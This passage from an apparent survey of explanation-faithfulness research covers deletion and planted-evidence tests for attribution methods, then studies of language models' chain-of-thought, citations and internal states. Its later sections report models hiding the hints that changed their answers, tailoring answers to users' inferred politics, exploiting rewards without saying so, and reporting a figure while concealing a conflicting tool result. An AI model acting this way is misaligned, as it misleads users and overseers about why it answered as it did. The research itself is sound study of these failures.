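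Sarpong and Commey point out that such measures of fidelity are not equivalent. One measure they list checks whether the attribution scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a neutral baseline. Some explainers guarantee this by design, so they always pass. A false explanation can also pass easily. If an explainer gave "dull" a score of 0.45 for model R and every other word 0, the total would be correct.

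### When the altered input is strange

R and W have rules that cover any text, but a real network has learned only from the kinds of text in its training data. Deleting words can produce text unlike that data. Removing "plot" leaves "The is dull and the acting wooden", and keeping only the adjectives leaves "dull wooden". Suppose a network ignores the word "plot" but gives lower probabilities for ungrammatical sentences, so that deleting the word lowers its probability from 0.95 to 0.7. An explanation citing "plot" would then have a comprehensiveness of 0.25, although the word played no part in the original prediction.

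This is called the off-distribution or out-of-distribution problem, because the altered inputs don't come from the distribution of the model's training data. The problem can also make a good explanation look bad. Akhavan Rahnama describes a picture of a bird for which LIME correctly highlights the bird's body. If we blank out the body and the network still classifies the picture as a bird, LIME scores worse on the test, but the network may be making a confident mistake about a picture unlike any in its training data.

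Correcting for strange inputs wouldn't settle the earlier dispute about suppressor variables, since the model really does use them.

### Retraining the model

An early remedy was to train a new model on the altered inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Researchers delete the highest-scoring pixels from every picture in a dataset, train a new network on the altered pictures, and measure its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on pictures with missing pixels, a large drop in accuracy probably means that the deleted pixels contained information about the label. In a test on artificial data, the researchers began removing informative features only after they had removed 75% of the inputs, and accuracy did not fall until then.

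ROAR takes a lot of computation, since the researchers trained five networks for each explainer at each level of deletion. *GANMEX* (2020) also points out that the result depends on a series of retrained networks, so it is more informative about which features matter in the dataset than about the original model. The earlier example of retraining a network like R without ratings shows the same drawback. Redundant evidence is a similar problem, because accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed.

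The positions of the deleted pixels can also reveal the class. Suppose an explainer always highlights the bottom left corner of horse pictures and the centre of car pictures. After deletion, a new network could tell horses from cars by where pixels are missing, and its high accuracy would count against the explainer. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warned of this problem.

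A later method, ROAD, filled in the missing pixels instead of retraining the model. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), the work that introduced ROAD showed that the shape of the deleted area did leak information about the class. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR and ROAD are both persistently biased towards blurry heat maps.

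Filling gaps realistically also has a drawback, because the filler may restore the deleted evidence from the rest of the input. If we deleted "3/10" from our review and used a language model to fill the gap, the words "dull" and "wooden" would probably lead it to write another low rating. R's output would then stay at 0.95, and the true explanation would appear wrong.

### Fine-tuning on random gaps

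*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) reduces both the computation and the leakage by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share of each input. The gaps don't depend on any explainer, so they can't reveal what an explainer highlighted, and one copy can be used to test every explainer.
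2. To test an explanation, delete a random selection of the parts it cites, but never more than the share used in fine-tuning.
3. Measure how often the copy's answers change from right to wrong.

For example, suppose we can delete at most 10% of a picture's 1,000 pixels, and an explanation highlights 400 of them. If we had planned to delete half the highlighted pixels, we could delete only 100 instead of 200.

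To test whether the scores were reliable, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from an established method and replaced increasing proportions of each with noise, producing six versions in a known order of quality. They then checked whether each test recovered that order when it deleted the most important pixels first. In the table, 1 means the order was correct and −1 means it was completely reversed. SmoothGrad Squared and Grad-CAM are two ways of making heat maps.

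| Explanations | Pictures | Ordinary deletion | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad Squared | CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad Squared | Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 |

With Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary deletion and ROAR both tended to rank noisier explanations above cleaner ones, possibly because Grad-CAM highlights one smooth patch while noise scatters the deleted pixels, and scattered holes may damage a picture more than a single hole. But on short film reviews, ordinary deletion already ranked the versions correctly, so the problem is not equally serious everywhere.

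The experiment assumes that the original explanations were good. If Grad-CAM had highlighted the wrong area to begin with, adding noise might have improved its explanations. The method also shares a weakness with ROAR, though probably to a lesser degree. The fine-tuned copy is not quite the model we wanted to explain and may have learned to use other evidence.

### Training the model for the test

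Madsen and colleagues (2026) call an attribution faithful, relative to a particular model, set of interventions and tolerance, if it meets two conditions. Agreement requires the scores to predict the effects of the interventions to within the tolerance. Validity requires the model's training to have prepared it for the altered inputs or internal states that the interventions produce. Ordinary deletion usually fails the validity condition.

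An explanation of a model's output on a given review can be faithful under one set of interventions and unfaithful under another. Suppose W's training did include reviews with missing words, and we measure effects as changes in probability. If we only delete one word at a time, scores of 0 for "dull" and 0 for "wooden" are perfectly faithful, because neither deletion has any effect. If we also allow both words to be deleted together, those scores are no longer faithful, because they add up to 0 but the observed effect is 0.45. The best additive scores are then 0.15 for each word, and they are wrong by 0.15 for all three deletions.

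Madsen and colleagues met the validity condition by training a language model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct text with randomly masked words, so masked words are normal input for it. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, which shows that a model trained this way can still be useful. But the developer has to plan for explanations in advance, because language models are usually trained to predict the next word from text without masked words. Madsen and colleagues say masking can be added later by fine-tuning, but they expect weaker guarantees.

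### Randomising the model

Randomisation checks avoid the problem of strange inputs by altering the model instead of the input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced the check described earlier, in which researchers replace a network's weights with random numbers. The argument is that the weights contain what the network has learned, so an explanation useful for finding faults should change when the weights change. For the model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a gradient explainer returns (w₁, w₂), so new weights always produce a new explanation.

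Researchers can randomise the layers cumulatively or one at a time. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a related check, in which researchers train a second network on the same pictures with shuffled labels and compare its heat maps with the original network's.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), all the image explainers that used unmodified gradients were sensitive to randomised weights. For integrated gradients, the correlation between the old and new heat maps fell to about zero as soon as the researchers randomised the last layer.

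*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the check's results depend on the task, so failing it is weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. The paper repeated the check on pictures that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original check, now highlighted the object that determined the label and gave visibly different maps for a random network. When a picture contains one prominent object, heat maps for a trained network and a random one may look alike because there is little else to highlight.

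Passing the test shows only that an explanation depends on the model. For the linear model, a faulty explainer could return (w₂, w₁), giving each feature the other's weight. Its output would change with every new set of weights, so it would pass, but it would be wrong whenever w₁ and w₂ differed.

### Planting evidence

Researchers can test whether an explanation is right by comparing it with an answer they already know. They add a feature to the training data so that the model must rely on it, then check whether explanation methods detect that feature.

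Adding a feature that predicts the label is not enough to test an explanation, because the model may ignore that feature. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built an early benchmark of this kind and found that some explainers were more likely than others to overstate the importance of features that mattered little. But Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a network trained to recognise backgrounds could ignore an object in the foreground, even one that matched the label. They also tested a dataset from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, in which every background matched the animal. A network could be accurate using either the animal or the background alone, so the background was not necessarily the right explanation.

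Zhou and colleagues solved this by making the original evidence useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced the labels with ones assigned by coin flip. They then altered only the pictures labelled "positive", for example by adding a watermark. A network that used only the birds would be right about half the time, so one with an accuracy above 95% had to be using the alteration.

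More generally, if researchers keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, a network that doesn't use the planted feature has an expected accuracy no higher than the larger of r and 1 − r. The networks could also use the watermark's absence, by answering "negative" when they found none, so Zhou and colleagues counted as correct the area where a watermark would have been, even in pictures without one.

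Researchers trained 100 networks on pictures with five kinds of alteration, including blurring, changes of colour and watermarks, and 70 of the networks reached an accuracy above 95%. Nearly all the importance should have gone to the altered area, but none of the five explainers did this consistently. SHAP did best, giving the altered area 69% of the importance on average when that area covered 40% of the picture. Explainers often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. SHAP also did better with more visible watermarks, although people need the most help with the less visible ones.

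In a similar experiment on beer reviews, Zhou and colleagues changed every article to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in reviews with the other. The labels were again random, so the articles were the only evidence. The networks were over 97% accurate, but the articles received only 10.3% of the attention on average, little more than their 7.9% share of the words. This is strong evidence against reading attention weights as importance scores for words. The low attention doesn't show that the networks overlooked the articles, because this type of network mixes information from neighbouring words before it computes attention.

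They also tested two-part systems like those Jacovi and Goldberg examined, which predict from a selection of the words. Most selected the articles almost perfectly. But when half of each review contained articles unrelated to the label, the systems sometimes selected those too, even though the predictions didn't depend on them.

### Planted words in film reviews

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted evidence in real text while keeping the original task. They copied some reviews from a dataset, inserted invented words at random positions, set each copy's label according to one of three rules about those words, and added the copies to the original data.

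- Under the single-word rule, one invented word means "negative" and another means "positive".
- Under the context rule, these words count only if a third invented word is also present.
- Under the order rule, the label depends on which of two invented words comes first.

The last two are more like real shortcuts in film reviews. For example, "3 out of 10" indicates a negative review, but the number 3 alone doesn't, and neither do the same words in a different order.

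They checked in two ways that the networks relied on the planted words. On test texts labelled by the rule, networks trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time. Networks trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, which suggests that the networks could still do the original task.

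The table shows how often each explainer's top-ranked words were the planted ones on IMDB reviews. Only the top word counts under the single-word rule, and the top two count under the others. BERT is the network discussed earlier, and the LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word.

| Explainer | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, order | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, order |
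|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so each word's gradient is also a list, which researchers have to reduce to one score. Treating the list as a vector and using its length worked very well for BERT, while using the mean of its entries worked badly. This choice may explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used the mean, had found planted single words in only 12% to 13% of cases on SST-2. Changing the baseline for integrated gradients from zeros to BERT's mask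 token also raised the result for the single-word rule from 0.59 to 0.99.

No explainer was best throughout, and one that scored perfectly under the single-word rule could score 0.35 under the context rule. Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, but many are larger.

### Birds with removable parts

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) combines known features with training on altered inputs. It builds on FunnyBirds, an existing dataset of computer-generated birds made of six parts, such as wings, tail and beak. The combination of parts determines the class. Some training pictures lack one or more parts, so a bird without wings resembles pictures the model was trained on. The true importance of a part is the fall in the model's output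 when that part is removed, so explanations are judged against the model's own behaviour.

In September 2026 they extended this to three other kinds of data: black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, time series made by tracing each outline and recording its distance from the centre, and tables with three numerical features. For the tables, they measured a feature's importance by lowering the feature's value by one hundredth of its range.

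They tested nine explainers, though not all on every kind of data. The table gives the similarity between the explainers' scores and the true importances, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Explainer | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | not tested | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | not tested | 0.642 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
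| RISE, which hides random parts of the input | 0.343 | 0.522 | not tested |

No explainer came close to a perfect score on silhouettes or time series, and the ranking depended on the measure. LIME had the lowest similarity on silhouettes but the highest AUROC-style score, 0.932. The gradient scored 0.500, no better than chance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME divides the picture into regions, which separates the bird from the background, but still fails to identify which parts of the bird matter.

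The gradient's near-perfect score on tables is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers defined a feature's true importance as the effect of a small change to it, which is close to what a gradient measures. Integrated gradients, as they used it, compares each feature's value with zero, so it may have scored lower partly because it measures something different.

The framework also shares the problem of redundant evidence, because it removes one part at a time. If it were applied to words, it would penalise an explainer that correctly cited both adjectives for model W, even if every altered review resembled the model's training data.

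### Does success carry over to ordinary models?

Bastings and colleagues found that success didn't reliably carry over from one planted rule to another or from BERT to an LSTM, which is a good reason for doubt. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues likewise describe their synthetic tests as a complement to evaluations on real applications.

Planted evidence is also unusually easy to find, because it is normally confined to a few words or one area and determines the label by itself. Ordinary evidence may be weak, redundant or spread over a whole text. On BERT, a gradient explainer found a decisive planted word almost every time. But in the tests by Kamp and colleagues, where the data contained no real pattern, a gradient explainer showed the strongest bias toward particular positions and words. An explainer can evidently be reliable when the evidence is strong and still produce misleading highlights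 when there is little to find.

When a model can use both planted and natural evidence, experimenters no longer know exactly how much importance each should get. Zhou and colleagues varied r, the probability of keeping a bird's original label, from 0.5 to 1. They used Shapley values to calculate that, in a perfect classifier, the planted feature should get at least 1.5 − r of the importance, or at least 0.7 when r is 0.8. Many of the heat maps gave the planted feature less than even this lenient minimum.

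Another option is to use natural text in which the task determines the evidence. *QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) used networks that classify whether a passage contains the answer to a question, and treated the sentence with the answer as the correct explanation. Removing that sentence lowered the networks' confidence much more than removing all the others, and a passage with one sentence missing still reads like ordinary text. But this result is an average over many passages. An earlier study had also found that a single sentence was enough to answer the question in only 86.4% of cases, so the network may have used something else in any particular passage.

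Failures on planted evidence are more informative than successes. If an explainer can't find a word that determines BERT's answer, we have little reason to trust it with subtler evidence in BERT, though it may work on another network. An explainer that finds the word has met only a minimum requirement.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers test explainers on models with known evidence before using them on the real model. The test is more useful when the two models are more alike. Developers who suspect that a sentiment classifier relies on ratings could insert a made-up rating, several words long, into a copy of its training data. They could then train the same kind of network on that copy and choose an explainer that finds the inserted words. If that explainer highlights "3/10" when applied to the original network, they could delete the rating as a further check.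 The method works only for shortcuts that somebody has already thought of.

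## Whether language models' stated reasons report the evidence they used

Asking a language model for its reasons may not reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Shown the film review, a model might answer "negative" and explain that the plot is dull and the acting wooden. This explanation would be true of a model that worked like W but false of one that worked like R. Either model could give it, since anyone who reads the review can see that these are good reasons to call it negative.

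*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes language models' self-explanations as "highly plausible, questionably faithful". Developers train the models to be coherent and helpful, and the models tend to agree with their users, so they often give the reasons people expect. People find such explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong. A fluent explanation also seldom looks odd enough to make somebody investigate, as a heat map that highlights the corner of a photograph might.

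Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt the fidelity of self-explanations partly because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that models' statements about their own states, such as "I'm uncertain", can change with the wording of a situation even when the state stays the same. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend also judging self-explanations by whether they help people act, but still consider fidelity necessary because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

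Comparing a language model's explanations with the evidence another model used doesn't establish whether they reflect the language model's own evidence. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, had the language model DeepSeek-R1 classify texts and explain its answers, then checked the explanations for words that a simpler classifier relied on. When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned more words that supported the label and fewer that counted against it than when it was wrong. The scoring probably accounts for some of this difference. If the classifier correctly answers "positive" and DeepSeek-R1 answers "negative", any words DeepSeek-R1 cites for "negative" count as contradicting evidence. Patil acknowledges that the comparison doesn't directly measure fidelity to DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning.

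Deletion tests have problems too. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a language model may give different answers to the same prompt, that removing a comma can change its answer, and that it may predict the same sentiment even after every emotional word is deleted. They treat an unchanged prediction as possible evidence that an explanation citing those words was unfaithful, although the model may still have used the words when they were present. Many researchers therefore add something to the prompt instead of deleting from it.

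### Planting a hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a typical version of the hint experiment.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, say B. The hint might be that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, or a tag that appears to contain the answer key.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changes to B.
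4. Check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint, and report the percentage of cases in which it does.

Researchers can plant evidence in a prompt by adding a hint that the answer is B. If the model's answer then changes to B, they have good reason to think the hint changed it, because they added nothing else. A few answers might have changed to B anyway, since models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt. Researchers could estimate how many by replacing the hint with an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

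Experiments on whether a model's stated reasons report the evidence it used usually check its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its final answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023. According to Young, they added biasing features to the prompts for difficult reasoning tasks, and these features influenced the models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought.

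Later work focused on reasoning models, which developers train to produce long chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, made models exploit hints more often, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

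*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models described a hint's influence much more often than other models did. DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek model.

Young tested 12 reasoning models with published weights on 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and these rates had little relation to model size. All three studies tested DeepSeek-R1 and got very different results for it.

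| Study | How often DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| Chen, Benton and colleagues | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Young, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% |
| Young, judged by keywords, then by three other models | 94.8% |

Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen, Benton and colleagues, and the company that ran DeepSeek-R1 may have updated the model. But neither difference can explain the gap between the last two rows, which describe the same outputs. The keyword search accepted any reasoning that mentioned the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on it. Across all 12 models, the rate for the professor hint was 97.3% by keyword search and 53.9% by Claude Sonnet 4's judgment. The models apparently mentioned the professor nearly every time but often presented the answer as their own conclusion.

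A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. A user who reads only the answer will therefore usually not learn about the hint. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised, but the gap doesn't show concealment, because a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

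The rate at which models acknowledge misleading hints may also be a poor guide to the rate for useful ones. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Hints that arrive through tools

A model working as an agent gets much of its information from tools, such as a search of the user's emails. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether the source of information affects what the model discloses. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle refugees, and the hint concerns the user's political views. The researchers put the same text in either the user's message or a tool's output. Some texts stated the user's views directly, while others, such as a browsing history, left the model to infer them.

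When their answers matched the user's preference, all 15 models stated a decision to tailor the answer in their reasoning less often if the hint came from a tool rather than a user message. They also did so less often if they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

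The results depend less on a particular keyword than some of Young's do, but they are weaker evidence about what caused the model's answers. Each preference has two opposing sides, so an answer could match the user's side by chance. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by including only cases where the model took no firm position without the hint, but they didn't establish for each answer that the hint had produced it.

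Reasoning can be unfaithful without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and defend it in different ways. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when we swap the rivers. If it compares lengths in one case and drainage areas in the other, the comparison probably didn't decide the answer. Reasoning models did this less often than other models but were not entirely faithful.

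### When an omission is a misstatement

An explanation fails the hint test if it omits the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that the test counts explanations as unfaithful when they are only incomplete. Suppose two language models both say that the review is negative because the plot is dull. If one works like W, its explanation gives a true reason but omits "wooden". If the other works like R, its explanation omits the rating and gives a false reason. Both explanations would fail a test that checks only for missing evidence.

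The paper first reproduced the usual result. When a hint changed the answers of three small models, at least 80% of their chains of thought didn't mention it. In one of several further tests, the researchers replaced the whole text of these chains of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, they concluded that the reasoning had mattered. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with one kind of hint.

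They also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint, counting only responses that gave the hinted answer. If c of n such responses mention it, the chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With 16 responses and the professor hint, the chance was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4b, though below 0.5 for the other two models. The paper takes the increase as a sign that the model's explanations are often incomplete rather than false.

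That conclusion doesn't follow from the increase alone. If a model mentioned the hint at random in one response out of eight, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be about 88%, whether the explanations that left it out were incomplete or false. The paper replies that random mentions would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, but the chance hardly rose with more responses when the hint was a tag or a pattern of black squares. However, a model that mentioned the squares at random once in a thousand responses would have only a 1.6% chance of mentioning them at least once in 16, so random mentions could produce that result too.

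The paper's strongest evidence comes from separating two ways a hint can affect an answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given question x and chain of thought c, and let x′ and c′ be the versions with the hint.

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Suppose the probability of B is 0.10 with the old reasoning and no hint, 0.30 if we add the hint but keep the old reasoning, and 0.45 if we leave out the hint but insert the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it. The direct effect is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and the indirect effect is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer rather than only justifying it afterward.

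But reasoning can influence an answer and still mislead the reader about it. A hint might lead the model to list only the arguments for B, which would then help produce the answer without revealing why the model chose those arguments. The explanation may be true as a claim that the arguments played a part, but it is probably false as a claim that they were enough to settle the question, because the model chose C when it had the same question and knowledge without the hint.

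Readers usually assume a worked solution is complete. Jacovi and Goldberg's revised definition considers how people read an explanation, so many of these omissions would count against fidelity. The paper is right that reasoning that omits the hint can still contain true sentences, but it fails to explain why the model chose B instead of C.

### Citations

Many systems retrieve documents, answer a question from them and cite them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A reader may take a citation to mean both that the document supports the answer and that the model got the answer from it. Reading the document is enough to check the first claim but not the second, which is about the model. Wallat and colleagues draw this distinction in the title of their paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*.

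Suppose a model learned during training that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. It could answer from memory, then cite a retrieved page that gives the same date. The citation would be correct, but the page would have played no part in the answer. To test this, we could change the date on the page to 1923 and ask again. If the answer became 1923, the model must be able to use the page. If it remained 1932, the model probably relied on memory, although it might have used the original page and rejected the edited one because it contradicted that memory.

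De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, used a deletion test to find the evidence for answers about scanned documents. They hid each element of a page in turn, such as a paragraph or table, and measured how much less probable the answer became to a model. The score for an element is

Δ = log(perplexity with the element hidden) − log(perplexity with the full page)

Perplexity is lower when a model assigns the answer a higher probability. If hiding a table reduced the probability of a one-word answer from 0.8 to 0.2, the table's score would be ln 4, or about 1.39. The researchers took the highest-scoring element as the evidence and discarded cases where another element scored nearly as well, which excludes much redundant evidence.

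They then asked 16 models to answer the questions and point to the evidence. Without further training, even the largest models rarely scored above 35% at pointing to the evidence, and the smallest often scored below 10%. These scores show that models are bad at locating the element that supports an answer, but they don't directly measure fidelity, because the reference is the same for every model. A model that used a different element and cited it accurately would lose marks. Running the deletion test separately on each model, with its own answers, would avoid this. De Grandis and colleagues describe an existing method, ContextCite, that does something similar for text. It deletes random parts of the context and fits a simple model to the changes in the response's probability, much as LIME does.

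### Replacing Texas with California

Researchers with access to a model's internal states can look there for the evidence it used, instead of relying on what it writes. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a study in which Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to predict whether a model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model began its chain of thought did as well as a monitor that read all of it, and probes applied afterward did better than the monitor.

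A probe doesn't show what the model uses, so researchers also alter internal states and see what happens. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) as its standard. They asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model might have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or memorised a direct link between the two cities.

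Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features contributed to which others. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers associate with a concept. The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer. When they replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

Replacing Texas with California produced the capital of California, which should not have happened if the model had linked Dallas directly to Austin. This is good evidence that a later part of the computation used the state to find its capital. If the model had explained that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, we would have reason to believe that explanation.

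One limit of the experiment is that Lindsey and colleagues drew the graph from a proxy network, so the features belong to the proxy. But they observed the effect in the original model's answer, which makes the test partly independent of the proxy. The result also doesn't rule out a second, redundant route to "Austin", or a different circuit that would explain the answer equally well. Šekrst and Geld note that this kind of analysis takes a great deal of human effort for each prompt.

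### Turning internal states into text

Anthropic's researchers have tried to make internal states easier to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate an activation, the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes at one point in a text, into English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both adapted from the model it explains. The verbalizer turns the activation h into a description, and the reconstructor, which sees only the description, tries to recover h. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction,

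‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖²

Researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained. It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it recovers every activation perfectly.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to better reconstructions and penalized it for moving too far from its initial style, and the score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

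The researchers tested the descriptions on a rhyme. Given a first line ending in "had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on both versions and added a scaled copy of the difference between the two resulting activations to the model's activation at the line break.

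When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The experiment shows that the description identified something that influenced the rhyme, but the reconstruction probably captured only part of it.

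In another case, a model didn't disclose the evidence it used. Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a user would naturally have assumed the figure came from the tool. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this, showing that both figures influenced the reply but the model's earlier figure had more effect.

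### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that successfully reconstructing an activation from a description doesn't show that the description is faithful. They imagine describing an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to identify the activation. The second part is about what the activation does, and it could be false without lowering the reconstruction score. Similarly, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first helps explain how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

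An experiment in *how robust are natural language autoencoders* supports the objection. The researchers trained two NLAs on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, one in the usual way and one starting from deliberately false summaries. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, but a language model that checked the second NLA's claims against the original text judged 99.3% of them implausible. The second NLA may have explained nearly as much variance because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly. An NLA trained on only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, still explained 67%.

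That experiment used a small model and little training data. The NLA for Opus 4.6 made correct claims more often, about 64% of the time for a text's theme but only 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting true claims from its descriptions harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. This is some evidence that the reconstructor responds to whether claims are true, but the pattern was noisy. Šekrst and Geld also point out that the deleted claims were only about the input text, which anyone can check, and not about the model's reasoning.

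Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing these in other ways, as they did with the attribution graph, rather than relying on reconstruction alone. In another case, Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, and the researchers then found training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

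They also ran what amounts to a hint experiment, in which the user asked for an odd number but a line of code in the prompt rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did mention it. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and used the difference to alter the activation, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. The effect was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce the setup on the public version of the model.

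Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state influenced the answer, but argue that this state could equally have been a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. This disagreement matters less for the question of what evidence the model used, because removing the line of code had already shown that the answer depended on it, and the NLA's description included that line although the model's reply didn't.

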